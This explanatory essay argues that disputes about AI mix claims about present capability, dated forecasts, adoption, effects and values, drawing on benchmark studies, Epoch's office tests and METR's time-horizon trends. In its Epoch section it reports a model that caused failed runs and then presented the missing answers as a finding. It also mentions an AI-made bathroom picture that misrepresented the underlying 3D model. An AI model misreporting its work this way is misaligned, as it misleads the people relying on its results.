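# Why disagreements about AI often come down to forecasts of its capabilities, and how to separate present from future claims

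## The kinds of claim inside an argument about AI

Economists, safety researchers, lawmakers and the public have long disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up growth, destroy jobs or endanger people, and about what governments should do. Many of these disputes mix claims about current AI systems with claims about systems that people expect later. Some writers propose that people who seem to disagree about economics or politics are mostly making different forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and by when. This proposal has serious critics, and at least one research team has tried to measure how far it holds.

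Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts participants in the argument over AI and work into the Alarmed, the Patient and the Excited. In that argument, one person might say, "AI will take most office jobs," and another might reply, "AI is overhyped." These statements may not contradict each other, because each can stand for at least five kinds of claim and the speakers may have different ones in mind.

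| Kind of claim | "AI will take most office jobs" | "AI is overhyped" |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Today's systems already do a clerk's work | Today's systems still fail at simple things |
| Future capability, by a date | By 2030 AI will do nearly all desk work as well as a person | Progress will level off well short of that |
| Adoption | Firms will switch as soon as AI is cheaper | Firms will need decades to reorganise around it |
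| Effects, given capability and adoption | Firms that use AI will cut staff | Staff will move to work that AI makes more valuable |
| Values or policy | Governments should protect workers now | Governments should leave the technology alone |

A person can consistently hold views from both columns. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all desk work by 2030, but expects firms to need decades to reorganise around it, could sincerely say either sentence.

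*Capability* means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. In slides for the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites a study in which AI passed the bar exam and notes that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. "AI can pass the bar" and "AI cannot do a lawyer's job" may both be true of the same system. A common measure of capability, the *time horizon*, includes a condition about reliability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon still fails half of its ten-hour tasks, and many employers would want it to be more reliable than that.

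A *forecast* is a claim about a future state with a date and, ideally, a probability. Neither slogan has a date, but the three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) do. Each *scenario* describes what AI might be able to do by 2030, and the researchers asked economists, AI company staff and others how likely each one was. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, along with paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers. The researchers counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today.

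*Adoption*, which economists also call diffusion, is how widely and deeply people and firms use a capability that exists. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the scenarios described capabilities only, and that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting AI into existing systems could delay its use. An insurer could keep a full claims department for years after software became able to process the claims. A manager who calls AI overhyped may mean only that the firm bought it and nobody uses it.

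An *effect* is a result of a capability and its adoption, such as growth, job loss or harm. Suppose every consultancy already uses AI that analyses data cheaply and well. The economist Alex Imas, cited in the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, reasons that consultants would then have more time for the rest of their job, which would matter more. A job built around one or two core tasks, such as truck driving, would have nothing left once a machine took them over. He concedes that the good outcome for consultants depends on workers finding new roles as fast as automation spreads. Someone who doubts that they can will expect layoffs, even while agreeing about what the AI can do and how widely it is used.

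People who agree on the facts and forecasts can still disagree about values and policy, and no further forecast will settle that disagreement. For example, two people may agree that a fifth of clerks will lose their jobs within six years, but one thinks cheaper services justify the losses and the other thinks the state owes those clerks a living.

Writers often combine several of these claims in one sentence, and occasionally say so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they mean the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader can accept the description but reject the prediction.

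### The thesis and its critics

In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that "[s]incere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about future AI capabilities." He sorts people by which of three ideas they take seriously. He calls each idea a pill, internet slang for something that changes how a person sees everything else.

The "AI pill" is the recognition of what AI can already do. Mowshowitz thinks most people don't yet recognize this, because they have used only ChatGPT, for minor tasks, and remember its failures from years ago. The "AGI pill" is the belief that AI will be able to do much more. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people, though definitions vary and a careful writer gives one. Mowshowitz means AI that can do most digital work, most of the time. The "ASI pill"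 is the belief that AI will reach *superintelligence*, doing nearly everything better than the best people. Mowshowitz describes this as AI doing approximately all things better than "you" within our natural lifetimes.

People can therefore accept none of the three ideas, or accept only that present AI is useful, or also expect much better AI, or expect superintelligence as well. Mowshowitz calls only the last two positions reasonable, and holds the last himself. He says most economists and policy staff accept at most that present AI is useful. He gives the example of people who assume today's price is permanent and so object that AI will be too expensive for some task. He wants people who expect AGI but not superintelligence to write down their *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change their view on the larger dispute. Most of all, he wants them to name the least impressive thing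 they believe AI will never be able to do.

The word "sincere" narrows the thesis. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that life will not change much after AI takes off, Mowshowitz takes this as reassurance for an audience, not a forecast.

The economist Tom Cunningham holds the same view of economic forecasts. He concludes, in a line Karger and colleagues quote to contest it, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He gives less weight to differences over AI's current impact, the speed of adoption and how well AI's services can substitute for human ones. His evidence is a table of published growth forecasts. Earlier that autumn, in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) described the recurring arguments at a conference and called for more forecasts of economic impact, along with better theory and measurement of capabilities.

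*What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay that announced a series of discussions on AI policy, applies the idea to disputes that look moral. The investor Marc Andreessen lists "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among the bad ideas he considers enemies. Daniel Faggella, on the other side, says AI labs will advertise safety the way oil companies advertise emission cuts. The essay attributes such hostility largely to unstated factual assumptions. Opponents of regulation tend to think that AI will not be that big a deal, while supporters think that it could soon have a massive impact. The essay acknowledges that some disputes are about values. For any policy position, it recommends asking what someone must believe for that position to make sense.

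The essay's leading example shows how easily different kinds of claim get confused. In October 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar panels that captures the sun's entire output. Two months earlier the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. The essay presents these as very different scenarios. The two men probably did picture different futures, but one person could consistently make both forecasts, because Christiano gave modest odds on a capability and Cowen gave a best guess about an effect.

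A similar confusion makes the thesis look stronger than it is. Mowshowitz describes people who expect AGI but not superintelligence as believers in bottlenecks, such as finite chips, the time actions take, and persistent red tape. Those are largely beliefs about adoption and effects, and a person could hold them while accepting superintelligence. He also relays an exchange about whether a "superpersuasive" AI could get a high-speed rail line built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years for under $50 billion. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said no. Mowshowitz says essentially yes, though the AI would have to take over at least the California government on the way. The capability is given in the question, so the two men appear to disagree about an effect, though Ball may be picturing a weaker persuader. One reader of the essay suggested that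 intelligence might be like roundness, in that a thing can always get rounder but each further degree makes less difference. That could count as a claim about capability or about effects, and no definition will sort every such case.

Karger and colleagues reject Cunningham's conclusion outright, citing a survey in which economists differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Fisher and Severini (2025) object for a different reason, arguing in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily disagreements about the technologies. Their "transformationalists" and "skeptics" disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame is right for predictions about technology, and what path technology follows in the long run.

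Much of this is compatible with Mowshowitz. A person's opinion on whether a machine can be intelligent directly affects their forecast of what machines will do. Read this way, Fisher and Severini explain where capability forecasts come from and give a reason to doubt that technical expertise alone can settle them.

An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists interested in philosophy, gives less support to the thesis that disagreements about AI often come down to capability forecasts. It traces arguments about AI to five underlying disagreements: whether language models can be conscious, whether to govern AI before harms appear, whether more capable systems will tend to absorb human values, whether models can produce new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers or augment them. The dispute over new explanations is close to a capability forecast, and according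 to the essay, predictions of when AGI will arrive depend on it. Agreement about future capabilities would do much less to settle whether a machine is conscious, or to persuade someone whose deepest political instinct is precaution.

### The swap test

A thought experiment can test whether a dispute about AI comes down to capability forecasts. Suppose two people who disagree swapped their forecasts of AI capability but kept all their other beliefs. The forecasts account for the whole dispute if each person would then adopt the other's original position, and for none of it if neither would change their position.

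For a numerical question such as economic growth, the working-out takes one formula:

expected outcome = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × outcome in that scenario)

Suppose there are two scenarios, rapid AI progress and anything slower, and three people who forecast annual growth.

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
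| A | 80% | 6% | 2% | 5.2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| C | 80% | 3% | 2% | 2.8% |

A's figure is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2%, and B's is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4%. If they swap probabilities, each gets the other's original figure, so they disagree only about AI progress. A and C already share a probability, so a swap changes neither figure. The 2.4-point gap between them comes entirely from their different estimates of how rapid progress would affect growth.

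B's and C's forecasts differ by only 0.4 points because two large disagreements, over how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise the forecast, happen to offset each other. If they swapped their probabilities of rapid progress, B's forecast would rise to 5.2% and C's would fall to 2.1%, a gap of 3.1 points. News could also end their near-agreement. If rapid progress became certain, B's forecast would rise from 2.4% to 6%, while C's would rise only from 2.8% to 3%. Anyone who had grouped B and C together as sceptics would be surprised by how differently they responded.

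Real disputes will usually be partly about how likely rapid progress is and partly about its effects. Karger and colleagues work through an invented pair, called D and E here. D gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. E gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Overall, D expects 4.4% growth and E expects about 2.8%. If they swapped probabilities, D's figure would fall to 2.6%, slightly below where E began, while E's would rise only to about 3.8%, short of where D began. Most of their dispute is therefore about the probability, and some of it is about effects.

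How much of the gap remains depends on whose probability they both adopt. If both adopt D's 40%, about 0.6 of the original 1.6 points remain. If both adopt E's 10%, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points and changes sign, because a scenario that both think unlikely adds little to either total, however differently they imagine it. Disagreement about effects therefore matters more as people grow more confident of rapid progress, so the thesis could be accurate for people who doubt rapid progress but not for those who expect it.

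The test also depends on both people meaning the same thing by "rapid". If A pictures robots in every factory and C pictures only very good software, their disagreement is partly about capability, but the arithmetic counts all of it as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues concede that their own scenarios, which combine office skills with physical ones, leave some room for this, though they judge the distortion small.

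Running the test on real people requires each person's probability for each scenario and their *conditional forecasts*, meaning forecasts of what would happen if a stated condition, such as rapid AI progress by 2030, came true. Karger and colleagues collected both from respondents who included *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Their questions covered, among other things, *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, which is economists' usual measure of gains from technology. They then applied a *variance decomposition*, which does for a group roughly what the swap test does for two people, by splitting the spread in a set of forecasts into the parts that come from different sources.

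Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observe that public debates about AI rarely end in precise, falsifiable forecasts. These debates usually lack *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Without them, a claim such as "AI will take most office jobs" can never be proved false, because the person who made it can always answer "not yet".

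## Why people disagree about what AI can do today

People who follow AI closely can describe the same system in opposite terms, even though claims about the present ought to be easier to settle than forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what happened that October when staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the same model ordinary work from their own office and found that they would have rejected or revised every piece it produced.

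Someone who read only OpenAI's announcement might think the AI could do nearly anything, while someone who read only Epoch's report might think it couldn't do a job. They would disagree even though both were well informed and had understood what they read.

### Which AI people have tried

Much of the disagreement arises because people judge AI by the systems they have used. Some of the people Mowshowitz complains about in *The Three AI Pills* dismiss AI because it once sent them to a closed store or recommended the wrong number of pizzas. These mistakes may well have happened, but each was made by a particular model at a particular time, and the person who remembers it may not have checked newer models since.

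Price matters too, because someone who tries a free chatbot once and someone who pays for the newest model are talking about different products, though both call them "AI". Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, its strongest general model in November 2026, on its paid plans, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That month, OpenAI's Noam Brown promoted GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that beats the best human minds in some domains for $20 a month. Even subscribers to the same product can see different performance depending on the reasoning setting. Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum reasoning setting but only ties with its rivals at a lower one.

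Few American employees use AI often enough to keep up with what it can do. In August 2026, Gallup found that 16% used it daily at work, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 13% in Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, according to Kemp (2026) in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. A year before the August survey, when Gallup surveyed 23,068 employees, 10% used AI daily and 45% at least a few times a year, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Use was heavily concentrated in that earlier survey, with 76% of technology employees using AI at work.

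These questions are all about present behaviour. The answers fit Mowshowitz's picture of a public with little experience of the best systems, but they don't show what employees think AI can do, now or later. Someone who never uses AI could overestimate it as easily as underestimate it.

### Uneven ability

Two people can both use the newest model and still form different opinions of it, because its ability varies so much from task to task. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls this jaggedness. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI narrowly, as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

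Mollick's tests show what the "almost" covers. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys, for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. He then asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 as something fun. It researched all 35 major works on the list and got its facts right, but its first version was a joyless course website with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it noticed none of them itself.

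Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for an original research paper. The model chose a question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also had not registered its plans in advance, as he had asked it to. A programmer who saw the keyboard games and an editor who received the 182 pages would describe this model very differently.

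The same unevenness appears in test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

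### Doing it once and doing it reliably

Anthropic says that one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. This is good evidence that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, but little evidence of how often it would succeed again or what would happen with a tenth of the computing budget. Some people take "AI can build an operating system" to mean that AI has done so once, while others take it to mean that AI would succeed again.

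Repeated trials help to separate the two. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in one spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five of its attempts, by OpenAI's account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt must lie somewhere between 62.5% and 92.5%. The low end applies if it always failed the remaining questions, and the high end if it got each of them right four times out of five:

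0.625 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.925

The same results could support both "it gets nine in ten right" and "it gets more than a third wrong at least some of the time". Which matters more depends on the job. An occasional miss is acceptable to someone who checks every answer, but not to someone who wants to run the process unattended, especially on long jobs. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole job right about 60% of the time.

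People also set different standards for success. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. By late 2025, models reached that level on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of scoring a 9, or "superior", never passed 50% at any task length. A manager who needs passable memos and a law firm partner who needs superior work could both cite this study accurately and disagree about whether AI can do the work.

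AI's remaining failures are getting harder to see. On AA-Briefcase, a 2026 benchmark of office work, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first but fully solved only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable output. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several documents. A user who checks only the obvious requirements will count many of those failures as successes.

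### Benchmark scores and real work

Most benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade, which favours work with a clear right answer. Hong and colleagues add that designers often calibrate benchmarks to tell new models from old ones, without comparing either to people, and that companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. Some newer benchmarks use realistic office tasks to get around this. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to track real usefulness. But they found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

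One of the three was OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, wrote more tasks in the same style and ran the leading models on both sets. Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks and 65.3% on Mercor's, while xAI's Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%. Of the five models listed, Fable 5 did worst on the public set and best on the new one. Harder tasks would lower every score but would not obviously reverse the order. Some developers may therefore have fitted their models more closely to the public version, though Mercor has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

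Epoch's office tasks depart further from the usual format. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff wrote a rubric for each task, using the criteria by which they would judge a human colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

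Satisfying 65% of the items does not put AI 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because the items a model satisfies may be the easy ones, and one bad error can spoil the rest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples to copy, Fable 5.1 made one too crowded to read easily.

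Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer systems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Yet the two score almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

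| Model | Round | Average share of the employee standard met | Standing on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 65% | 166, just behind the leaders |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 65% | Joint first |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 82% | 174, a record |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 65% | Level with Fable 5.2 |

A buyer relying on the index would have expected the two November models to do about equally well, but at Epoch they didn't. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a paid contractor. These results come from one small employer whose staff study AI, and the models might rank differently at a law office or a hospital.

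The finding that the models failed every task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept on the list. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the models will keep failing everything on the list even as they take over more of the office's work. The result shows fairly well whether AI can do the hard parts of this job, but it is a poor measure of how much of the job AI can do.

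Human grading is slow and expensive, but AI grading can be unreliable. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes another problem, found in a bathroom design by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files as a client would, but concluded that it still needs human judges.

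### New studies of old models

People who have never used a chatbot may still know AI through published research, which takes time to produce. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far this research lags behind the best public models. They searched the scholarly database OpenAlex for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model to select, from titles and abstracts, the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the main model tested, usually the strongest in the paper, with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

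The model tested in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best models on Epoch's index, and the gap was widening by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which is a major version newer and a tier higher, are 7.9 points apart. These figures don't include the delay between testing and publication, during which the best models keep improving.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Of the papers available in full, 18.4% gave the date of their tests, so the researchers estimated the rest. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because teams that report dates are more careful and might also choose better models, or the estimated dates may inflate the larger figure.

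Age is only part of the problem. Some teams also tested the cheaper version of a model when a stronger one was available, and many didn't report their settings. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering disclosed whether that feature was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example in which a team tests GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt and no tools, then writes in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably concludes that today's systems can't diagnose patients.

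In medicine, the lag between a model's release and the publication of research on it has grown. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) draws on 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. In the 5,775 records where the lag could be measured, the average time from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Some of that increase is automatic, since a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached nearly 33 months, so they were moving to newer systems, but too slowly to keep the lag from growing.

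Randomised trials, the evidence that doctors trust most, had the longest lag of any original research. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The data suggest that this is because more trials tested discontinued families of models (about 62%, compared with 16% of preprints), rather than because trials take longer to run. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other designs. That group included only 22 trials, however, so slow trials may still explain some of the lag. Half of the trials didn't identify which version they had tested.

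None of this makes the old results wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any test on a newer model, and some of the reported failures might also occur in newer models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model tested was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. It also warns against judging a study by age alone. A 500-day-old study can still be the best account of what happened when people used a particular system. Even a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it tested one product but draws a conclusion about "AI".

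People may keep citing an AI benchmark result after newer systems have surpassed it. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a client's satisfaction. In October 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Epoch's office tasks cited the same 2.5% as if it described the best agent available. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, had by its 2026 update tested systems as recent as Fable 5 and seen scores increase significantly.

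### Do most people underrate AI?

Research that trails the best models would tend to make readers underrate them, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint about people who cite studies that were obsolete before publication. His broader claim, that most people underrate present AI, is harder to test. His evidence is mainly the people he argues with, who may not resemble the public. Gallup found limited use of AI, but also that employees with access to it at work don't generally dismiss it. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. These employees were judging their own output, and may have overestimated or underestimated the effect.

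Some well-informed people appear to make the opposite mistake and overrate today's AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that people who rely on benchmark charts greatly overrate what AI can do at work. He used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times longer.

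Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR, which produces the best-known measure of time horizons, bases task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. He is right, but allowing for the full tenfold difference would shrink them to three- or fourfold. His data also cover only AI companies, where staff may use older tools for easy work or give newer ones unusually hard problems.

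The correction matters for anyone who projects a steady doubling from today's level. Two forecasters who disagree 33-fold about that level start about five doublings apart, while two who disagree threefold or fourfold start no more than about two apart.

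## How researchers forecast different capabilities from the same evidence

People who agree about what AI can do today may still disagree about what it will do in 2030. Forecasters often start from the same charts, but some extend a measured trend, some reason from the abilities AI still lacks, and some expect AI to speed up its own development.

### Extending a trend

The chart that forecasters extend most often is METR's plot of time horizons. METR has kept the same basic method since Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks, and uses their average time as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

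chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

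In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A forecaster who expects that pace to continue can project it with one formula:

horizon after m months = 27 × 2^(m ÷ doubling time in months)

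If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 270 hours after a year, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, the pace METR first measured for 2019 to early 2025, it reaches about 90 hours.

METR's own data also support other doubling times. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Applying each to the same 27 hours gives very different forecasts.

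| Doubling time | Period behind it | Horizon after one year | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon (one working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | about 90 hours | 43 |
| 131 days | 2023 to January 2026 | about 190 hours | 27 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | about 270 hours | 22 |
| 89 days | 2024 to January 2026 | about 460 hours | 18 |

Choosing a row requires deciding why the pace rose. One explanation is that developers quickly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They could do so while it took up a small share of their budgets, but growth might slow once it takes up a large share. Epoch AI found that some measures of capability sped up around the time developers adopted this kind of training, but its index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows a model only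 five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, the faster trend partly reflects what developers chose to train for.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though none of the models had changed.

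Measurement is weakest for the longest tasks, where the projections begin. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) examined how much choices of method affect the results, using Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. The standard method gave 12 hours. Leaving out public tasks gave about seven hours, and counting every task under 15 minutes as a success gave nine, because the fitted curve became steeper. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

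Projecting to 270 hours also assumes that a seven-week project differs from a three-day one only in length. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can start without background knowledge and a computer can check the answer. Many seven-week projects depend on colleagues and undocumented history, and may have no clear test of success until the end. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some occupation is 100 times shorter than in software but grows equally fast, that occupation is about two years behind at the November pace and nearly four years behind at the older one. If its horizon grows more slowly, the lag increases over time.

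According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the results fit both the forecast that judgement will follow coding after a delay and the forecast that it will need something different.

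Forecasters face a similar choice with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam found that the length they complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. These findings are compatible, because agents can get much better at long tasks that they usually fail while still making occasional mistakes on short ones.

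### Arguments from missing abilities

Other forecasters start from what AI cannot do. They argue that general intelligence requires an ability that today's methods will not produce, so AGI depends on a new idea. If they are right, trend lines cannot predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows when someone will have that idea.

In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, described three debates about how far the present approach to building AI can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether advanced AI will remain a tool or become something else. Informed people disagreed on all three, so a forecaster had to take a position on each before giving a date.

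The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question behind that figure didn't ask for a date, though people often cite it as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher could doubt that scaling alone will work and still expect someone to find the missing piece within five years. The answer also depends on what counts as scaling up "current approaches". Since the survey, developers have combined larger models with much more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and tools such as code editors. One researcher might call that scaling and another might call it the new idea that the 76% thought necessary, so both could claim to have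 been right if AGI arrived this way.

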